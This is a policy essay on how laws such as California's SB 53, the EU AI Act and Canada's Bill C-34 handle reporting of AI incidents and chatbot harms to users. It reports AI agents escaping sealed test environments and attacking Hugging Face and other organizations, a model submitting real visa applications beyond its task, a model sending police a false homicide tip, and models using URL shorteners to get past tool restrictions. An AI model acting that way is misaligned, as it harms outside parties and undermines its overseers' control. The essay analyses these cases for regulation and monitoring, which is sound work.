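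In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's Chinese-language commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this exclusion leaves a loophole for the models that caused the summer's incidents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and that companies cannot assume these models are exempt.

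The Hugging Face attack is a poor test of this question because it involved both a model that OpenAI was already selling and an internal prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the attack to the AI Office.

GovAI recommends that lawmakers explicitly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use in reporting rules. This is the clearest improvement lawmakers can make, because customers and outside researchers are unlikely to notice what an internal model does until it reaches someone else's systems.

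### Near misses

The October guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can voluntarily share near misses with the three agencies. SB 53 does not require developers to report them, and the AI Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents. GovAI wants to make near-miss reports mandatory.

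The case for reporting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Hoefer argues that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed in one accident. A collection of near misses could also show which safeguards stop agents in time, which disaster reports rarely do.

What counts as a near miss depends on how the law defines an incident. Under California's definition, the attack on Hugging Face resembles a near miss, because agents escaped but nobody was hurt. Under the federal definition, it was a control incident, and a near miss would be something like a firewall blocking an agent's attempt to leave its test environment.

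A duty to report near misses would not necessarily have exposed OpenAI's problem earlier. If the duty had depended on whether the event created a foreseeable risk, the staff who let the test continue after the June alert might have decided in good faith that it did not. A better rule would list observable events, such as any agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be sealed, so that staff could apply it without predicting what the agent might do next.

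### When the clock starts

Hoefer uses the Philadelphia tip to distinguish when an incident happens, when the company detects it and when the company tells someone. The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police on October 7.

Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that its Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, and probably another one to two weeks to tell them. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

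Most legal deadlines would have applied only to the last and shortest part of that delay. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If the law had covered the tip, Anthropic might well have met that deadline. It would probably have missed a limit of 72 hours from discovery, but meeting that limit would have brought the news only about a week earlier.

Slow detection seems to be common. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed its test records in July, and they dated back as far as April, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. To shorten the delay before detection, a law would have to regulate monitoring itself, for example by requiring developers to review agents' activity within a fixed number of days and to keep the logs. The October guidance recommends monitoring and tamper-resistant logs,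 and GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, it also matters whose knowledge counts, because the people who see the first signs of an incident may not be the ones who decide whether to report it, as happened at OpenAI. SB 53 does not specify whether a company discovers an incident when an engineer sees the evidence or when a manager understands it. Starting the deadline with the engineer gives companies a reason to pass bad news upward quickly, while waiting until a manager understands the evidence benefits companies whose managers are not told.

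The EU has more detailed rules on this. For AI systems used in high-risk settings, the reporting period starts when the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide for companies, lists maximum reporting times of 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the most severe incidents.

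The AI Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the Act, does. Signatories must send a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack on July 19 and 20, so a 5-day limit would have expired around July 25.

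Deadlines this short make sense only if the first report can be incomplete. The EU allows providers of high-risk systems to file an initial report and complete it later, and SB 53 lets developers amend theirs. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, it waited a month to tell the government. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

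In mid-September, OpenAI had already announced an internal framework meant to speed up its incident reporting, and disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models. The framework may well lead to earlier and more frequent disclosures, but it is self-regulation, because OpenAI decides what to include and can revise it whenever it likes.

The White House has demanded the shortest deadline. In October its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to report any incident with their models "immediately" and to repair the damage quickly. Within days the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to work out how companies should file these reports.

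The demand's legal force is doubtful. Fischer and Presta, writing almost two months later, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and the October guidance describes its practices as voluntary. A developer that did not report a breakout would be defying the White House but not clearly breaking the law. The risk of defying the White House may be enough to make most developers cooperate. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and notified each agency.

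### Who receives the report

Under SB 53, an ordinary report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. A 24-hour report goes to whichever law enforcement or public safety agency suits the emergency, because such agencies can respond faster, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The developer still has 15 days to file with the Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports about high-risk systems go to the market regulator of the country where the incident occurred.

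None of these arrangements ensures that the victim finds out. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell an organization that a model has broken into its systems or sent it false information, although that organization may be the only one able to limit the damage. The October guidance treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three separate tasks, and a binding law could do the same.

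The law should also specify where companies must send reports. OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare breach by emailing a general public inbox. A company may meet its duty to notify this way without reaching anyone who understands the report. Governments can prevent this cheaply by naming a contact who is always on duty and must acknowledge each report.

Other developers may also need a warning, since their models could fail in the same way. Several developers share information under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The agreement covers security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details about how companies use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response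 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that managing these risks requires timely notice to "the right sets of actors". According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

A company that operates everywhere could have to write four or five versions of the same report during an emergency. To reduce this duplication, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route breaks California law if it fails to follow the federal standard. California could therefore, in principle, make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in.

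### Three incidents under each rule

The table applies each rule to the three cases as if it had been in force at the time.

| Rule | Attack on Hugging Face | 20 visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Not reportable, according to state officials | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: 72 hours, from 2027 | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
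| EU AI Act: without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Disputed, though OpenAI notified the AI Office | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| October 2026 federal guidance: voluntary | Control incident | Probably a control incident | Arguable |
| White House demand: immediately, with doubtful legal force | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The state laws exclude both of Anthropic's cases, like the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. Nor did either model deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. The EU's broader list of harms does not help much, because an unprocessed visa application and a tip in a spam folder did no serious damage to anyone's health, rights or property.

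The federal guidance separates the two cases because the instructions differed. In the visa case, Anthropic had told the model to work on a practice form, so submitting the real one went beyond its task. Hoefer considers this very close to the federal definition of a control incident.

Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions, by contrast, banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions. Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions". The tip is a control incident only if inventing evidence in a murder case broke an implicit policy and was a significant action. Most people would probably agree that it met both conditions, but a company's lawyer could reasonably argue otherwise. The word "implicit" is important because a definition that covered only breaches of written rules would reward operators that write few of them.

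The White House demand covers everything in the table because it refers broadly to incidents involving developers' models. Without a narrower definition, it would also cover many incidents of no interest to officials.

### How wide the definition should be

Anthropic's October report describes a trivial incident in which some of the company's models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching webpages. The models defeated a restriction without being instructed to, so the incident comes close to the federal definition. A large developer may see something like it every day. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report that developers file. If the office received thousands of reports about shortened links, its staff could miss the one about an agent that had taken over a server.

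A wide definition can also weaken companies' own monitoring, because managers have a reason to discourage staff from looking for odd actions if each one creates legal paperwork. SB 53's supporters could reasonably argue that a short list of grave events was the only version that companies would accept and a small state office could handle.

However, the events of 2026 are strong evidence against that list. GovAI says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had attacked, and AI developers' own announcements. The European Commission has a wider definition of incidents and stronger powers than California, but in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Without a count, a regulator cannot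 tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

Missed warnings are also harder to correct than excess reports, because an agency that receives no reports has no evidence that its threshold is too high. If it receives too many, it can raise the threshold, sort the reports with software or ask for less detail.

The law can serve both aims by treating grave and minor events differently. American carmakers already send individual reports of deaths and injuries but only quarterly counts of complaints and warranty claims. An AI developer could likewise report within days whenever an agent enters someone else's system, takes control of the developer's own infrastructure or contacts a public authority without permission, even if no harm results. It could report lesser control failures and near misses as quarterly totals by type, and keep the underlying records in case an official asks for them.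 All three incidents in the table would then require a prompt report, while the shortened links would be counted in the quarterly totals.

California would need new legislation to do this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. That review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

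## Harms to chatbot users that only the company can see

Harm to an ordinary chatbot user is much harder to identify than a server break-in by an AI agent, where an investigator can point to a date and a damaged system. The harm may build up over months of private conversation, and often only the company has a complete record. The user's family may not know the conversations exist, and a coroner has no particular reason to look for them.

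Cause is also hard to establish. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so a user's suicide does not prove that the chatbot contributed to it. The conversations may even have delayed the death. To find out, a researcher would have to compare many users, including those who recovered, and the company holds their data.

State laws on frontier developers don't help here because they are written for catastrophes. California's SB 53 measures catastrophic harm one incident at a time, so a thousand suicides after a thousand separate conversations would not count as a reportable event. The EU's AI Act treats a single death as a serious incident, but only if the model led to it, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

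### What 0.15% of users means

The best-known public figure comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from it. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. By the same arithmetic, about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

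The 1.2 million figure measures distress among users, not harm done by the product. In a large federal survey, about 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with 800 million users would have many suicidal users even if its answers were perfect. The figure is also weekly. Someone who talks about suicide every week would be counted in every estimate, so multiplying by 52 would not give a total for the year.

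Outsiders also cannot check how well OpenAI's system detects these conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish the rates of missed cases or false alarms. Suppose that 1.2 million is the number of users the system flagged. A system that caught 80% of 600,000 people at risk and wrongly flagged 0.09% of everyone else would produce that number. So would a system that caught 60% of 2 million people at risk and had no false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but without the error rates nobody else can tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

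OpenAI also set the definition itself. Its figure for users counts only explicit indicators, while its figure for messages, 0.05%, also counts implicit ones. The company warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these. If a later estimate for users were 0.10%, the public would not know whether fewer users were in danger or OpenAI had changed what it counted.

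Regulators would find it more useful to know how often ChatGPT answers these people badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The clinicians who graded the models' answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a failure rate also depends on who grades the answers.

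The largest gap is what happened to these users afterwards. OpenAI can see that someone stopped writing, but usually can't tell whether that person found help, lost interest or died. Matching conversations with death records could show which of them had died, but would require identifying people who never agreed to be studied.

### Deaths that came to light in court

Most of the known deaths became public because relatives found the conversations and went to a lawyer. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

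Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

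The suits had some effect on the companies. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced changes it planned to make over 120 days, such as sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

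Lawsuits are a slow way to inform the government, though. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, sued Character.AI 22 months later. Lawsuits can also end before the most useful evidence comes out. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others, so no trial in those cases will examine what the companies knew.

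The cases that reach court are also an unrepresentative sample. They depend on a relative who could unlock the phone, conversations that the user had not deleted, and a lawyer willing to sue a technology company. A case involving someone who lived alone is unlikely to get that far. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore reflect a few dozen deaths or many more, and they cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are safer than they were a year ago.

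### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had noticed a danger to other people eight months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, she also injured about 25 people.

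Around ten days later, the public learned of OpenAI's internal review of the attacker's account, which ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) credited The Wall Street Journal with revealing. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, then confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system had detected the account, staff had reviewed it, and OpenAI had banned it for breaking its rules. The company did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its test for a referral. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported a police spokesman's confirmation that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shooting.

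What happened during the review is less certain. About a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to call the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is not a neutral source, because it is a law firm that represents the Raine family. British Columbia also alleges, in a lawsuit it filed in California in September, that the review team recommended a referral and OpenAI's leaders refused. No court has tested that claim. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the conversations.

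Mother Jones published excerpts from the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations in September and November. On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the chat logs in the court file, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for secrecy on several grounds, including British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

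The unsealed complaints quote the attacker telling ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes another exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly assured her that it would not call the police. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Even with the logs public, outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to know which messages the reviewers had read when they decided not to call the police.

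O'Leary explained that OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it will consider a referral, and that mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI began this change some months before her letter, and under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. OpenAI did not promise in the letter to re-examine other accounts it banned under the old test, although that would be the obvious way to look for similar cases.

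Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". All of OpenAI's changes are voluntary, and the company can reverse them without outside approval.

### How regulators learned what social media did to children

Social media companies also held the main evidence about their products' effects on minors, and regulators saw much of it only after leaks and lawsuits. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. In that research, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for most of the problems it had studied, more of the struggling girls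 said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That may be a fair reading of the research, but regulators could not have judged it before Haugen copied the documents.

Lawsuits revealed more. Dozens of state attorneys general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023, alleging that it had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. Another dispute became public only in November 2025, when court filings in a separate case described an experiment from 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week had reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result, while Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

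Companies may have learned from this history that internal research can become evidence against them. A law that only makes a company disclose what it finds gives it a reason to stop looking. AI developers have the same incentive, and a cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI against repeating work like its October 2025 estimate.

### The duties that exist so far

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is the main American attempt to require companies to report figures regularly. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes tools that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, but it probably includes ChatGPT. Since January 2026, operators have had to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People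 injured by a violation can sue.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The reports must not include information that identifies users, and the office must publish the data. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thinking using evidence-based methods.

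But the number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. It could rise because more users were in danger, because the company got better at noticing them, or because the chatbot started recommending a helpline at the first mention of sadness. A company that missed half its suicidal users would report a lower number than one that found them all. If ChatGPT's recommendations to the Tumbler Ridge attacker had counted as crisis referrals, that one user could have added more than 500 to the total. Operators also do not have to report how often their chatbots encouraged users to self-harm, or how many users they know to have died.

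The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can ask much more detailed questions. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harmful effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. These orders are compulsory, and the FTC can issue them to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But the answers describe the situation at one moment, and the public may wait years for the results. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

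Canada's proposal is broader. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced in June, four months after the shooting, would create a Digital Safety Commission with power over large chatbot services. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Each operator would also submit a digital safety plan with its assessment of the risks, the number of user complaints about harmful answers, and a summary of any research it had done on harmful behavior by its chatbot. Regulators would therefore not have to wait for a whistleblower like Haugen to learn about that research.

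The bill also deals with the decision OpenAI made in June 2025. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of a threat to someone's life. Each company would also have to disclose its criteria for contacting the police, how often it had done so and in what circumstances. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* points out that these provisions require companies to disclose policies and statistics, not to report each incident. A company that had never contacted the police would have to disclose that, and people could then ask why.

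In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee and likely to change, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants changes to the Criminal Code. Law professor Robert Diab considers those unnecessary because the bill's new duties would already make it easier to take AI companies to court, according to *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

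### Reporting a user and reporting a product

Even after Tumbler Ridge, there are serious objections to having AI companies tell the police more. People tell chatbots things they have not told a doctor or a parent, sometimes because they fear what the doctor or parent would do. If they expect a company to pass their words to the police, many will stop writing, and the chatbot will be unable to direct them to help. Someone determined to hurt others can switch to a freely downloadable model on a private computer, where no company is watching.

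False alarms would also be common, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning a killing, and a detection system correctly classified 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would catch about 79 of the 80 and wrongly flag about 8 million other people, including novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. If human reviewers then kept every real case and dismissed 99.9% of the false ones, the police would still receive about 8,000 reports about harmless people, or about 100 for each report about a dangerous person.

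Those reports can also do harm. Edelson recounted that OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers who arrive unannounced could distress a young person. Such visits can also be fatal, as in 2020, when a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellbeing check. In a country that punishes homosexuality or political dissent, the authorities could use a channel built for reporting violent threats to imprison people for either. According to an Epoch Times article critical of the Canadian bill's AI provisions, unclear duties, combined with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, would push companies to do more than the law requires.

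Even psychotherapists, who have far more training than content reviewers, have only a limited duty to warn. In California, a 1976 court decision has required them to take steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argued on December 7 that it has no such duty toward the people its users might hurt, according to Bot Mutiny.

These are good reasons to keep the threshold for calling the police high and have trained people apply it, but much weaker reasons to let each company set the threshold in private. OpenAI already scans conversations and has employees read some of them, so its users have lost some privacy whether or not it ever calls the police. Canada's plan to publish guidelines and count referrals would let outsiders see where the threshold is. But the bill's phrase, "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk, is a far looser test than OpenAI's old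 one. If the commission adopted that phrase without narrowing it, companies could send the police a large number of weak reports.

Privacy is a weak objection to reporting a product's harm rate to a regulator. A harm rate describes the chatbot and needs no names, unlike a police referral, which identifies a person and may include their most private messages. Without telling the government who had talked about suicide, a company could report how many users its system flagged, how often that system is wrong, and how often the chatbot's answers broke the company's own rules. Whenever it changed a definition, it could publish one year's figures under both the old and new versions so that readers could still follow the trend.

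Privacy becomes a concern again when the regulator checks the numbers, because somebody has to read real conversations. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, since what they say about their families, schools and jobs can identify them. Clinicians could avoid part of this problem by writing a standard set of invented conversations and running it through every company's chatbot and detection system each year. This would show which dangerous messages a system misses and how the chatbot responds to them, without exposing any user. It would not show how many real users are in danger. For that, a regulator would still need access to a sample of real conversations or have to trust the company's figure.

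## Penalties, immunity and confidentiality: getting companies to report

A company that discovers a harm usually has some idea of the consequences of reporting it, which may include lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed product. Staying silent often has no consequences for the company. A government can change these incentives by punishing concealment more heavily, by being more lenient with companies that come forward, or by keeping their reports from the public.

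### When reporting pays

A simple formula shows how large a penalty has to be. Let D be the cost of disclosure to the company, including lawsuits, lost business and any fine for the incident itself. Let p be the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and F the added penalty for hiding it. A company that reports pays D for certain. A company that stays quiet pays nothing if nobody finds out, and both D and F if somebody does, so silence costs p(D + F) on average. Reporting is cheaper when

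D < p(D + F), which is the same as p > D/(D + F).

Suppose that disclosure would cost a developer $50 million. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report, so a developer that stayed silent and got caught would lose at most $51 million. Reporting is cheaper, on average, only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. A developer that thought it had a 90% chance of getting caught would still save money, on average, by saying nothing.

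Lawmakers can also offer a safe harbor, a promise of reduced or no penalty for a company that reports promptly and candidly. If the safe harbor halves the cost of disclosure to $25 million, and a company caught hiding an incident still pays the full $51 million, p has to exceed only 49%. Without a safe harbor, California would need a maximum fine of about $52 million to get the same result. The discount works only if it depends on reporting, because if lawmakers halved the cost for every company, including those that hid incidents, p would still have to exceed 96%.

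Other laws allow larger fines than SB 53. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose model developer's worldwide revenue. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), that would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers would have seven days to report, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, and the fine could reach $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offense.

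The table applies the maximum fines to the same $50 million incident.

| Rule | Added penalty for hiding | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 98% |
| SB 53 with a safe harbor that halves the reporter's costs | $1 million | 49% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 94% |
| Proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, 100 days late | $200 million | 20% |
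| EU AI Act, company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | 8% |

Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real thresholds are probably higher. Honda paid $35 million for failing to report death and injury claims, or about $20,000 per claim, and a single serious injury can cost a carmaker far more than that. SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less to report incidents but sets no fine for them. Their F is therefore zero, and under the formula they never gain by reporting.

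### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats F as a fine, but a company caught hiding something can lose much more than money. Cruise paid a little over $2 million in fines and settlements after its driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian. It also lost its permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. The power to revoke those permits gave California a far stronger threat than any fine. Frontier developers don't need a comparable license to train or run a model in the United States.

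Executives may also face prison, and their company cannot serve the sentence for them. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to probation. A manager who remembers that case may insist on reporting an incident even if the company would save money by hiding it.

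The chance of discovery can also change. It rises with the number of employees who know and the time they have to talk, and outsiders can raise it further. Companies may misjudge it badly. OpenAI probably did not expect strangers to find its agents' messages on a German programming wiki.

Developers also deal with the same officials for years, so an honest report can earn trust that helps them later. It can also draw unwanted attention. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications its model had submitted. The White House then demanded that all developers disclose incidents immediately. A rival that had found something similar and not reported it would have avoided that attention.

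Companies sometimes report when the formula predicts they won't. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents that no American law clearly required them to report. The formula is therefore more useful for judging laws than for predicting what a particular company will do. Under SB 53, officials depend for reports almost entirely on a developer's goodwill, its fear of bad publicity or its belief that the truth will come out.

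### The advantage of not knowing

The formula also assumes the company knows about the incident. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents has nothing to report.

Suppose the $50 million incident has a 20% chance of coming out on its own. If it does, a company that never looked for it pays the $50 million but no penalty for hiding, because it hid nothing.

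| What the company does | Average cost with a $1 million fine for hiding | Average cost with a $200 million fine for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | $10 million | $10 million |
| Finds the incident and hides it | $10.2 million | $50 million |
| Finds the incident and reports it | $50 million | $50 million |

The larger fine removes the advantage of hiding an incident, but it also makes finding one much more expensive. Under the small fine, finding the incident costs the company almost nothing extra because it can hide what it found, but under the large fine it costs $40 million more than never looking. If a government raised the fine and did nothing else, companies could become more honest but know less about their own models.

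The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found a similar effect in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), a theoretical study of manufacturers deciding whether to research the dangers of their products. In their model, companies that must disclose what they learn do less research than companies that may withhold bad findings. Mandatory disclosure can still leave customers better informed, but the reduction in research makes this benefit smaller.

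Companies have other reasons to look for faults. A developer that finds one early can fix it before it causes a worse accident, and Anthropic reviewed its old test runs after the Hugging Face attack although no law required it to. But a voluntary review is easiest to cut when money is short or lawyers are worried, and nobody outside the company would know it had been skipped.

Lawmakers can deal with this by making monitoring a separate duty, with a penalty that applies whether or not the company missed anything. In the example, a developer that expected to pay more than $40 million for failing to monitor would no longer gain from ignorance. This violation would also be easier to prove than a hidden incident, because inspectors can ask the company to show them a working monitoring system without having to search for an incident they only suspect occurred.

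Monitoring is useful only if the records last. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never have found it. A coalition of more than 120 organizations has proposed a framework called SAFE, which lists nine kinds of evidence developers should preserve, including prompts, the tools an agent used, its permissions and any human approvals. The software company TinyFish warned in *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* that leaving something off such a list can make an incident invisible. SAFE's duty to preserve evidence also begins only after a reportable event, so a company that has not noticed the event would have no reason to stop deleting its logs. Developers therefore need to keep basic logs of agents' activity all the time, and save more once they suspect an incident.

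The law can also treat a company as knowing what it should have known. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which receives reports about dangerous household goods, treats a manufacturer as knowing whatever it would have learned by investigating complaints with reasonable care. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have relied on its security leaders' ignorance of a message board that another team had seen in May. But lawyers could argue at length about what counts as reasonable care in monitoring thousands of AI agents, so a written monitoring standard would be easier to enforce.

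### Discounts for companies that come forward

The economic case for leniency comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violation carries a $100 million penalty and the government catches one violator in five, so a violator expects to pay $20 million on average. If the government lets anyone who confesses pay slightly less than $20 million, violators will prefer to confess. Breaking the law still costs almost as much as before, so the discount does not encourage more violations. The government saves money because investigators have fewer people to pursue, and violators avoid the risk of the full penalty.

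Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports a reduced penalty for companies that report themselves, though it is often mistaken for an argument for immunity. If companies that confess pay nothing, they have less reason to prevent violations. The right discount depends on how likely the government is to find out for itself. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of discovery and SB 53's fine, a developer would report only if the total cost of doing so fell from $50 million to about $10 million.

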